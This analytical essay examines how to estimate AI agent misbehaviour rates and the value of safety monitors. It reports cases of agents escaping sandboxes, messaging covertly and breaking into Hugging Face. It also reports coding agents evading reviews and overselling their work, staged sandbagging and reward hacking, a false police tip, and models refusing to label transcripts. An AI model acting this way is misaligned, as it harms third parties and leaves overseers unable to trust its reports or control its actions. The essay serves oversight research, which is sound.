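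*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate meant to catch faulty conversations flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate's zero was therefore uninformative about how often defects occurred. By the rule of three, applied this time to recall, a gate that catches none of 23 defects probably has a recall below 13%.

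The language model behind the gate had detected many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and nobody had connected the gate to the model's notes. These were faults in taking orders, such as adding the wrong items to a basket, and a safety monitor may work very differently. Still, an analyst who wants to use a count of zero should first check that a bad transcript would have led to an alert, for example by inserting a few staged bad transcripts.

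The rule of three also assumes that transcripts are independent, which is doubtful for severe misbehaviour. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents involved left about 1,300 transcripts, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). They were being tested, so the March figures for staff coding sessions did not strictly apply to them. But anyone who had used those figures to forecast severe incidents across the company would have expected at most a handful of bad transcripts, and this one episode produced more than a thousand.

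When one flaw in a model can cause misbehaviour in many transcripts, the number of separate opportunities for such a flaw to arise matters more than the number of transcripts. Suppose a company finds no misbehaviour in ten million transcripts from ten versions of a model, and a flaw in any version would have shown up somewhere in its traffic. The company has then seen zero flawed versions in ten, so the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next version is flawed is 26%.

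The 1,000 moderate alerts are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that they could all be false alarms. They came from ten million trajectories, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless trajectory in 10,000 would produce about that many.

### Correcting for false alarms

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their standard remedy is a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If *q* is the share of transcripts that the monitor flags, it consists of true alerts and false ones:

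$$q = b\,r + (1-b)\,f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

The correction subtracts the flags that the monitor would raise if nothing were wrong, then scales up the rest to allow for misses. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) tested it on simulated antibody surveys. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for a language model acting as a judge, with *r* and *f* estimated from examples that people have labelled.

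Correcting the share of flagged cases for a classifier's measured errors works well when the problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used this method to estimate how many add-on "skills" for AI agents have security vulnerabilities. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of skills. In a test on 200 labelled skills, the classifier found 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged eight of the 137 safe ones. The correction raised the estimate only to 26.5%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

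For rare misbehaviour, the correction is nearly useless on its own. The monitor with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.08% flags 810 transcripts in a million, from which the formula correctly gives a base rate of 20 in a million. But if the company believes the false-positive rate is 0.079%, it will get 40 in a million, and if it believes the rate is 0.081%, it will get zero. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.001 percentage points, the company would need to label about 31 million harmless transcripts.

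If the assumed false-positive rate is higher than the share of transcripts flagged, the estimate turns negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Some researchers then replace it with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for a classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. For a safety monitor, reporting only zero would be misleading, because it means only that there were too few alerts to stand out from the expected false alarms. The same paper also gives a confidence interval, which is more useful and allows for error in the share flagged and in the classifier's measured recall and false-positive rate.

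A simpler approach is for people to check the alerts. That removes nearly all the false ones, so the analyst no longer needs *f* and can divide confirmed alerts as a share of all trajectories by recall. Assuming ten million trajectories again, if reviewers had confirmed all 1,000 of OpenAI's moderate alerts and recall were 80%, the base rate of moderate misbehaviour would be 125 in a million. If they had confirmed half, it would be about 63 in a million. This method doesn't help when the count is zero, because zero divided by any recall is still zero, which is the same problem Zhang and colleagues had with their gate.

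### Two per cent of coding sessions

The best public evidence on how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Transluce. Transluce used a language model to judge about 8,600 real sessions. It looked for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check or review without the user's permission, and overselling, in which an agent gives the user a falsely favourable picture of its work. It found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

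Transluce staff gave Claude Fable a description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts, had it draft a detailed rubric for the judge, and edited the draft. They ran the rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge had called severe and revised the wording. Next they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case that each severe finding was wrong and decide whether to overturn it. Claude Opus 5 did the final judging.

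These steps mainly reduce false positives among the severe cases, and the rubric also tells the judge to treat anything unclear as not severe. Transluce found lies of omission particularly hard to spot, because the judge has to search a whole transcript for something that never happened. The severe rates may therefore be too low. But even a small false-positive rate would inflate them. If the judge had a recall of 80% and no false positives, a measured rate of 1.9% would mean a true rate of 2.4%. If it also wrongly called 1% of non-severe sessions severe, the true rate would be 1.1%.

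The measured rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on how severe a case must be to count. When Transluce included cases that were not severe, monitor evasion rose from 1.9% to 14.7% of public sessions and overselling from 1.8% to 34.7%. An analyst can use either definition, but has to average the harm per catch over the same cases. Multiplying the 34.7% by the harm from a severe incident would greatly overstate the monitor's value.

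The rate depends even more on the setting. The 1.9% comes from 4,990 sessions in a public collection called SWE-chat. In 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, the rate of severe evasion rounded to 0.0%, which means one case at most. Even with one case, the true rate for sessions like Transluce's is probably below about 0.13%, less than a tenth of the public figure. SWE-chat also does not represent coding agents in general. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected it from developers who work in public and chose to install a logging tool, and they warn in *SWE-chat* that these early adopters may not resemble other users.

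Part of the difference may come from opportunity, since many coding sessions involve no review for an agent to evade. Transluce suggests this as a reason why one user, whose instructions contained explicit rules for code review, had so many severe cases. A company with strict review rules might therefore record more evasion than one with none, even if both use the same agent.

One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe evasion cases, and without them the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives 1.6% to 2.3%, but it treats the 4,990 sessions as independent. Sessions from the same user share instructions, a codebase and habits, so a second session from that user adds less information than a first session from someone new.

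Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If each user contributes *m* sessions and *ρ* is the correlation between two sessions from the same user, then

$$\text{effective sample size} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\rho}$$

With 25 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1 between sessions from the same user (both figures are invented), 4,990 sessions would provide about as much information as 1,470 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 1.3% and 2.7%. The effective sample size falls further when some users contribute far more sessions than others.

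Transluce's breakdown by user allows a rough check of how independent the cases are. It lists 76 severe evasion cases from 21 users. One user had 41, two had six each, and the rest had one or two. Squaring the total and dividing by the sum of each user's squared count gives the equivalent number of independent cases, which is about three. It would be 76 if every case came from a different user and one if they all came from the same user. With so few, a new group of users could easily produce a rate half or twice as high.

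*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) started from 716 filtered sessions from the same collection, SWE-chat. About 31% of them came from a single code repository, so the paper sampled from each repository in turn, taking at most four sessions from any one. This gives a more varied sample, but a rate calculated from it describes the average repository more than the average session. A company needs the rate for the average session to estimate how many incidents to expect.

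The analyst can instead keep all the data and widen the interval. In a cluster bootstrap, the analyst creates a resample by drawing users at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. The analyst then includes all of each drawn user's sessions and recalculates the rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. About 37% of the resamples would leave out the user with 41 cases, while others would include that user two or three times, so the interval would reflect how much the estimated rate depends on that user. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that cheat on their tasks, clusters its intervals by prompt in the same way.

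### Reading what the monitor passed

A company can learn what its monitor misses by having someone read some of the transcripts that the monitor passed. OpenAI sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for review. Because the sample is random, each bad case in it represents about 20 in all the unflagged activity.

Suppose a monitor has produced 40 confirmed alerts, and a 5% sample of the unflagged transcripts contains three more bad ones. The estimated number of misses is then 60, so recall is about 40%. This estimate is imprecise because three is a small count. The 95% Poisson interval for the expected count is 0.6 to 8.8, which implies between 12 and 175 misses and recall between 19% and 76%. If the sample had contained no bad transcripts, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 60 misses.

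When misbehaviour is very rare, such a sample takes a long time to turn up any. If traffic includes 20 bad transcripts a month and the monitor's recall is 50%, the monitor misses ten a month, and a 5% sample has a 60% chance of containing none of them. Over a year, the sample would contain about six of the missed transcripts.

A lab can speed this up by sampling more heavily where it expects misses. It might read half of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold and 1% of the others, then count each bad case from the first group as two and each from the second as 100. This makes the estimate more precise if most misses score just below the threshold. But if a capable agent's worst behaviour gets ordinary scores from the monitor, the lab can find it only in the 1% sample, where each case found would raise the estimated number of misses by 100.

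Reviewers also miss bad transcripts. If a model reads the sample and recognises only 80% of them, the analyst should divide the estimate by 0.8. Errors that the monitor and the reviewing model share are worse, because a larger sample won't expose them. Hall and Thompson cite a warning from METR, which evaluates AI models and investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR used AI agents to read the transcripts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. A lab can look for shared errors by having people read part of the sample without seeing the model's verdict.

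Human reviewers' findings also need checking. In one batch of Zhang and colleagues' ordering conversations, reviewers raised 147 suspected issues. In a second round, a sceptic tried to refute each one, and only 85 were confirmed.

A sample of unflagged activity can include only activity that the monitoring system receives. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, spent three weeks inside OpenAI on an exercise whose aims included estimating what fraction of its agents' activity the system monitored. OpenAI had put coverage of its internal coding traffic at 99.9% in March. At that level, 10,000 of every ten million trajectories would go unmonitored, which would matter if misbehaviour were concentrated among them. If ten in a million monitored trajectories were bad, a base rate of 1% in the unmonitored ones would be enough to double the total number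 of bad trajectories. The company can estimate coverage by comparing its monitoring records with its computing records, but it has to investigate the unmonitored activity separately to learn how often misbehaviour occurs there.

### Recall on staged and recorded cases

Because real cases are scarce, most published recall figures come from staged ones. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that METR had assembled and people had labelled. The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. With false positives held at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' November summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, puts the reward hacking figure at about 98%.

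The sandbagging cases were mostly artificial. Researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its recorded reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might reason about it differently or not mention it at all. The reward-hacking test included harder cases that the auditors missed, so the average depends on how many of the cases are obvious.

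Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are ill-suited to catching nearly every case of bad behaviour but extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The auditors are useful for this only when the behaviour is common. Even at a base rate of 1%, an error of half a percentage point in the assumed false-positive rate would move the corrected estimate to about 0.5% or 1.5%. For rarer behaviour, people would have to check the alerts before using them to estimate a base rate.

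Two of the newer models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts. In deployment, such a refusal would leave a transcript unread. If a developer excludes refusals when calculating recall, it should subtract them from coverage, or it will overstate how much the monitor catches.

OpenAI's test is more persuasive than one built from staged cases because it uses real incidents, but it includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Suppose half of all incidents are conspicuous and half are well hidden, and a lab has recorded 90% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the hidden ones. A monitor that catches 95% of conspicuous incidents and 20% of hidden ones would catch 87.5% of the recorded incidents but only 57.5% of all incidents. If engineers had adjusted the monitor after studying the recorded incidents, its score on them would be even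 higher.

The range of 70% to 87% for OpenAI's urgent alerts allows for none of this, only for the chance variation in a sample of 93 incidents. Medical statisticians who borrow data from an earlier, somewhat different trial often count each earlier patient as a fraction of a new one, a method called a power prior. If an analyst counted each recorded incident as a tenth of a future one, the range would widen to roughly 45% to 95%. Its centre would barely move, so if the recorded incidents were easier to catch than future ones will be, the analyst would also have to lower the estimate. The analyst would have to judge how far to lower it, since the 93 incidents can't show this, but a random sample of unflagged activity may help.

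Transluce prefers natural sessions partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists awareness of being tested among the problems with fixed evaluations, and pairs those evaluations with adversarial audits and monitoring of real deployments. Real traffic avoids artificial scenarios, but the agents in it may still learn that they are being monitored.

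That possibility affects both the base rate and recall. In Gans and Holden's economic model of random audits, stronger auditing makes the violations it fails to deter better hidden. Suppose a lab announces stricter audits, after which bad transcripts fall from 20 a month to 12 and recall falls from 50% to 25%. Confirmed alerts would drop from 10 a month to 3. An analyst who still assumed 50% recall would estimate only 6 bad transcripts a month, half the true number. Recall therefore needs to be measured again after any large change in the monitoring or the agents.

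### Figures an outside reviewer needs

An auditor or a government institute can repeat these estimates only if the developer publishes counts as well as percentages. The most useful are:

- the total number of transcripts and how many of them the monitor saw
- the number of alerts at each level of severity and how many reviewers confirmed
- the number of test cases behind each recall figure, where they came from, and whether engineers had used them to adjust the monitor
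- the size of any random sample of unflagged transcripts, who or what read it, and how many bad cases it contained
- the number of separate users, tasks or events behind the confirmed cases

A reviewer needs to know the number of test cases to judge how far to trust a recall figure. If the same 79.6% had been measured on 930 incidents, the range would be 77% to 82% instead of 70% to 87%.

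## Putting a range on what missed cases and false alarms cost

The company choosing between monitors A, B and C thinks that a catch averts either $10,000 or $100,000 of harm and that a review costs either $25 or $75. A real company would have to estimate such figures itself from little evidence, because organisations rarely publish what an AI incident cost them.

### What an alert can still avert

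A missed case costs the harm that catching it would have averted, *h*, which has three parts:

$$h = D\,s\,a$$

- *D* is the damage if nobody intervenes.
- *s* is the share of that damage still avoidable when the alert reaches someone.
- *a* is the chance that this person acts on it.

A review the next morning can reduce the loss from the $40,000 failure by a quarter, so *h* is $10,000 if reviewers act on every such alert and $5,000 if they act on only half.

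The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much each part matters. OpenAI's agents were taking cybersecurity tests in sandboxes, virtual computers isolated from the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents got around the isolation through an internal server for software packages, which they also used to leave each other messages. Many were stuck on very hard tasks and looked for solutions online. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

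| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff investigate and let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over the package server. They rebuild it, and testing resumes on 7 July. |
| 9 July | An agent breaks out of its sandbox and reaches the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
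| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs, including the June alert, which came two weeks before the break-in. The alert averted nothing because staff decided the test could continue. Stopping that test might not have prevented the break-in, which came from later tests, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to look more closely at what its agents were doing.

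OpenAI's monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not cover these tests. In October, OpenAI described a replay in which its improved monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the sandbox escape, more than 30 hours before the agents compromised Hugging Face. Acting on that alert could have prevented nearly all the damage to Hugging Face. Acting a day or two later would have prevented much less, because the agents needed under 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters. OpenAI had tuned its monitoring to this kind of behaviour before the replay, so the monitor might be slower to recognise something unfamiliar.

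Nobody has published a figure for *D*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. OpenAI paused one kind of training on the models it meant to release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. An earlier alert would not have prevented all of this cost and delay, because OpenAI would still have discovered that its sandboxes were weak and had to fix them. *D* should exclude whatever the company would have spent anyway.

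Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported the only large sum made public: Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing, which OpenAI had not agreed to by late July. That is a negotiating position and may bear little relation to the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with its public models. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. So even if someone published the cost of this incident, it would be a poor estimate of the average.

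The break-in also shows that counting harm per transcript can overstate a monitor's value. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. Catching one of the first might have averted the whole incident, while catching the thousandth would have averted almost nothing. Multiplying 1,200 transcripts by an average harm per catch would assume that each catch averted a separate harm. For incidents of this kind, it is better to count incidents instead of transcripts and to replace recall with the chance that the monitor flags at least one transcript in time. If each of the first 20 transcripts had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the chance of flagging at least one would be 64%. It would be lower if the monitor tended to miss them all for the same reason.

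### A false tip in Philadelphia

An incident at Anthropic that same month did almost no direct harm. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

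Even if Hugging Face lost only 1% of what it asked for, its loss was at least ten thousand times the cost of discarding a spam message. An analyst who had seen only one of these incidents would have badly misjudged the cost of the other.

In the Philadelphia case, the false tip did no more damage after two months than on the first day, so a faster alert would have prevented almost none of the direct harm. It might have prevented much of the criticism, which was about the delay. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding this and other unintended actions on real websites. The disruption to its research may have done more harm than the actions themselves.

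### What a false alarm costs

False alarms are easier to price than missed cases because they happen often and mostly inside the company. If a reviewer costs $75 an hour, a $25 review takes 20 minutes and a $75 review takes an hour. A few weeks of timesheets would show which figure is closer.

Interrupting work can cost far more than reviewers' time. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes staff more likely to act on a real incident, but a false alarm can then halt legitimate research. Suppose the company in the example adopts a similar rule, 1% of its false alarms lead to a pause, and each pause wastes $5,000 of work. The average false alarm would then cost $100 instead of $50. B would still be worth $64,000 a month, but C would lose $53,600 a month because it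 raises more than twice as many false alarms as B.

A monitor that holds risky commands until a reviewer approves them delays work, and staff may also start avoiding tasks that trigger it. A company could estimate the delay by comparing how long similar tasks take with and without the monitor.

Budgets omit the cost of reviewers' declining attention, but an analyst can estimate it from the true alerts they miss. C's true alerts avert $246,400 of harm a month if reviewers recognise all of them. If 2,000 false alarms made reviewers careless enough to dismiss one true alert in 20, the company would lose $12,320 a month, or about $6 per false alarm. If they dismissed one in five, the loss would exceed C's net benefit of $46,400.

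### Multiplying ranges

With so few incidents to learn from, the simplest way to get a range for *h* is to estimate its parts separately and multiply them. Suppose an analyst's best guesses are $100,000 of damage, a quarter of it still avoidable, and a 40% chance that someone acts. Their product is $10,000. The analyst is 95% sure that the damage is right to within a factor of ten either way, the avoidable share to within a factor of three, and the chance of action to within a factor of two. (These figures are also invented.)

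Multiplying the three factors would put *h* within a factor of 60, but that would require all three guesses to be badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each quantity follows a normal curve, the combined factor *F* comes from

$$\ln F = \sqrt{(\ln 10)^2 + (\ln 3)^2 + (\ln 2)^2} \approx 2.64 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F \approx 14$$

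The 95% range for *h* is then about $700 to $140,000, or a factor of 14 on either side of its geometric midpoint. Nearly all the width comes from uncertainty about the damage. Knowing the other two parts exactly would only reduce the factor to ten.

The average of this distribution is about $25,000, two and a half times the best guess of $10,000, because the possible values stretch much further above that guess than below it. At 11 bad transcripts a month, an analyst who put $10,000 into the net-benefit formula would find B barely worth having, while one who used $25,000 would find it clearly worthwhile.

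Independence is a strong assumption here. A fast, capable agent may do more damage and leave less time to prevent it. Large values of *D* would then go with small values of *s*, and the average harm averted would be lower than the multiplication gives. The opposite is also possible, because large attacks often take longer to prepare, as the one on Hugging Face did.

### Asking experts

Someone still has to supply the factor of ten, and people who are simply asked for a range usually give one that is too narrow. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for getting better ranges. Engineers, environmental agencies and health economists have used it for decades, but using it for AI monitors would be new.

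Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which relies on discussion among experts. Each expert first privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a median and the quartiles. A facilitator plots the answers, and the experts explain their differences. They then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. The discussion can bring out a fact that only one expert knows, such as how long it takes to replace stolen credentials. But a confident or senior colleague can also sway the group, and a good facilitator can only partly prevent this.

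Roger Cooke's classical model combines the experts' answers by formula and gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Besides the real questions, experts answer perhaps ten "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each one, they give a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges miss the truth on six of ten seed questions is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tests. Cooke's score rewards calibration and, to a lesser extent, narrow ranges. The model can also give zero weight to experts whose calibration falls below a minimum.

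Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), checked the method on 33 professional studies. They worked out the weights from some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combined calibration with narrowness. The performance-weighted ranges were much narrower but somewhat less well calibrated. An analyst might reasonably prefer equal weights and wider ranges for a safety monitor, because the rare, expensive cases matter most.

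There is less evidence on SHELF, because it does not require test questions. Williams, Wilson and Wilson compared both methods with simple averaging in *A comparison of prior elicitation aggregation using the classical method and SHELF* (2021). All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best, but the comparison came from a single elicitation for one clinical trial.

Cooke's method is harder to apply to AI incidents because the analyst needs seed questions that resemble the real ones. Questions about staff hours spent on past security incidents would be good seed questions for response costs, but a poor test of whether an expert can judge the damage from a kind of failure that has never happened. With either method, experts will find it easier to estimate parts than totals, so an analyst could ask, for example, how many servers a company would rebuild if an agent had held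 administrator access for a day.

### Common small harms and rare large ones

A single bell-shaped or even lognormal curve may fit badly if most failures are trivial and a few are of a different kind. A mixture distribution handles this by giving each kind its own distribution and probability.

Di Francesco and colleagues used one for welds that fail in service. About three-quarters of failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost close to £50,000. The others are major, such as ruptures, and their cost follows a Gamma distribution with an average of £240,000 and a long upper tail. The average over both kinds is

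$$0.75 \times 50{,}000 + 0.25 \times 240{,}000 = £97{,}500$$

Major failures contribute £60,000 of this, although they are a quarter of all failures. Their share is uncertain in the model, with a 95% range of roughly 6% to 52%. Across that range, the average cost of a failure runs from about £61,000 to £149,000. The cost is then scaled to the type of defect, so a missed crack costs half as much as the worst kind of defect, and a missed patch of porosity (small gas bubbles in the metal) costs a tenth as much.

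The two values in the monitor example are a crude mixture of the same sort. Only 20% of catches are worth $100,000, but they account for $20,000 of the $28,000 average. If the company adds a third possibility, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a catch averts a $20 million loss, the average rises to about $48,000, making C a better choice than B.

The company could hardly refute that addition from its own records. At 11 bad transcripts a month, a case that large would occur about once in seven and a half years, so a year without one would be unsurprising. The company therefore has to estimate the probability from judgement or from incidents at other companies. For even larger harms, the average can depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate.

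### Putting deaths and illness in money

Some misuse can injure or kill people, and net benefit needs a monetary value for that as well. Health economists usually count health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year with an illness that people rate as half as good counts as half. Multiplying the QALYs gained by a price per QALY makes them comparable with costs:

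$$\text{net benefit} = \lambda \times \text{QALYs gained} - \text{cost}$$

The price λ varies widely even within Britain. NICE long used £20,000–£30,000 per QALY for most treatments, and in December 2025 the government agreed to raise this to £25,000–£35,000. In *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (2015), Claxton and others estimated that the health service gave up one QALY elsewhere for roughly every £13,000 it spent on something new. The Treasury's *Green Book*, a guide for all government spending, valued a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. If someone who dies loses 40 years of good health, the loss is valued at £520,000 using the 2015 estimate and £2.8 million using the Treasury's figure, before discounting future years.

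The York estimate measures what a fixed health budget could achieve if spent elsewhere, while the Treasury's is based on what people would pay to avoid illness or death. A company buying a monitor isn't spending from a health budget, so a figure like the Treasury's suits it better.

American agencies more often use the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation put at $13.2 million in 2023 prices. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure makes sense only for small risks spread over many people, not as a sum anyone would accept to die.

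Critics object to both approaches. Poorer people can pay less to reduce a risk, so an analyst who used each group's own payments would put a lower value on poorer people's lives. Agencies usually avoid this by applying one average to everyone. With QALYs, extending the life of someone with a disability counts for less than extending the life of someone in full health. Partly for this reason, the Affordable Care Act bars the research institute it created from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for what care is worth having. An analyst can respect that objection by counting every death averted equally, but this gives a few months of life the same value as several decades.

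Others object to putting any price on life. A company that agrees with them still has to decide how much to spend on monitoring, and that decision will imply a price even if no one writes it down.

### The price a choice implies

C catches 8.8 bad transcripts a month on average and B catches 5.5. C also costs $150,000 more, so choosing C over B makes sense only if the harm averted per catch is at least

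$$\frac{150{,}000}{8.8 - 5.5} \approx \$45{,}000$$

The company may find it easier to judge whether a catch is worth $45,000 than to come up with a figure itself. Its own estimate is $28,000. To reach $45,000, it would have to put the chance of a $100,000 catch at 39% instead of 20%, or believe that a missed case could kill someone. At $13.2 million per death, preventing one death in about every 750 catches would close the gap.

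The implied price depends heavily on the base rate:

| Bad transcripts per month | Harm per catch that justifies B over no monitor | Harm per catch that justifies C over B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 11 | $9,000 | $45,000 |
| 20 | $5,000 | $25,000 |

Someone who prefers C may therefore think that each failure is worse than the company assumes, or that failures are more common. At $28,000 per catch, C becomes the better choice at about 18 bad transcripts a month. A reviewer who wants to understand a lab's choice has to ask how bad the lab thinks each failure is and how common it thinks failures are, because the choice alone only puts a limit on the product of the two.

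Implied prices are also useful for comparing decisions. Tengs and colleagues compared public safety measures this way in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995). The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved, but some saved money and others cost billions. Moving money from the most expensive measures to the cheapest would have saved more lives for the same total. A lab makes the same mistake if it pays $45,000 per catch for one monitor but refuses another that would cost $5,000 per equally harmful catch.

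### Who bears the cost

The calculation so far counts only the company's own losses, but many of the losses from an AI failure fall on other people. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. The developer of the package server had to fix flaws that the agents had found. These losses don't appear in OpenAI's accounts unless a court, a contract or concern for its reputation makes it pay for them.

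Suppose each catch in the example prevents $28,000 of harm to the company and another $32,000 of harm to others. B is still the better choice for the company. When the harm to others is included, B is worth $280,000 a month and C $328,000, so society would be better off with C. But if each false alarm also cost a user $100 in lost work, B would be worth $200,000 and C only $128,000. Counting all the harm from missed cases while ignoring the harm false alarms do to users would exaggerate the case for strict monitoring.

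Liability can bring the company's costs closer to society's. Hugging Face's CEO is not suing OpenAI over the hack and instead asked for computing resources and full records of the agents' activity (TechSpot, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). Others did sue, claiming that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", and OpenAI calls the suit without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If OpenAI had to pay $100 million, it would count the whole sum as a loss. For society, the payment would only move money between companies, and the loss would be the original damage plus the cost of the dispute. An analyst who added the payment to the damage would count the same harm twice.

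An outside reviewer should therefore do the calculation twice, first with only the lab's own costs and then with the costs to everyone. If both calculations favour the same monitor, the lab has no financial reason to choose badly. If they favour different monitors, the reviewer knows how much the lab would have to pay, or be paid, to make the better choice.

### Costs that people notice

Even inside a company, the person who chooses a monitor may not feel its costs in proportion to their size. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, examine this for hospitals deciding whether to let radiologists use AI to find cancer. In their illustrative numbers, using AI more than doubles the value of the diagnoses, from 0.18 to 0.40. But in 1% of patients the radiologist misses a cancer that they would have found without it. An inquiry uncovers the AI's role in 80% of those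 cases, and each discovery costs the hospital 30 units in blame and lawsuits:

$$0.01 \times 0.8 \times 30 = 0.24$$

That term alone is larger than the whole gain of 0.22. In 2.5% of patients, the AI also finds a cancer that the radiologist would have missed, but hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis, so the hospital gets credit for only one in a hundred of these cancers. After some smaller terms are included, the hospital's own value falls from 0.18 to 0.15, so it is better off refusing the tool even though the tool helps its patients.

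Safety monitors have a similar problem. An incident that a monitor prevents may leave little evidence, while every false alarm interrupts someone who can complain. Dismissed alerts also leave a record. OpenAI's June alert became evidence of a missed warning, but a lab without such a tool would have had no alert to explain. A manager who worries mainly about blame might prefer a monitor that raises fewer alerts, even if it prevents less harm.

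Blame can have the opposite effect after a well-publicised failure, when a lab may buy an expensive monitor for that one kind of incident and neglect more common ones. A reviewer can separate the two kinds of cost by asking which losses in a lab's calculation would remain if nobody outside ever heard about the incident. The damage to Hugging Face's servers would remain, but most of the embarrassment over the Philadelphia tip would not.

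## Simulating the uncertainty and pricing perfect information

Once a company has a range for every uncertain number, it still has to use those ranges to make a choice. Health economists do this with probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA). They draw a value for every uncertain input at once, calculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times. *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis in cost-effectiveness models* (Hatswell, Bullement and colleagues, 2018) notes that many agencies that assess treatments require PSA, including NICE and its Canadian counterpart. The company can use the same draws to estimate how much it would gain, on average, from knowing the true values before it chose.

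### The steps of a simulation

1. Give each uncertain input a probability distribution.
2. Draw one value from each distribution, drawing linked inputs together.
3. Calculate the net benefit of every configuration from those values.
4. Record the results as one row of a table, with a column for each configuration.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.
6. Average each column and choose the configuration with the highest average.

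For the invented example of monitors A, B and C, four of the rows might look like this:

| Bad transcripts | Harm averted per catch | Cost of a review | Recall of C | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Net benefit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10,000 | $25 | 100% | $0 | −$20,000 | −$130,000 |
| 20 | $10,000 | $75 | 60% | $0 | $30,000 | −$130,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $25 | 100% | $0 | $70,000 | $50,000 |
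| 20 | $100,000 | $25 | 60% | $0 | $970,000 | $1,050,000 |

All the configurations in a row have to share the same draw. If the analyst drew separately for B and C, B might look better than C only because B's draw had more misbehaviour to catch.

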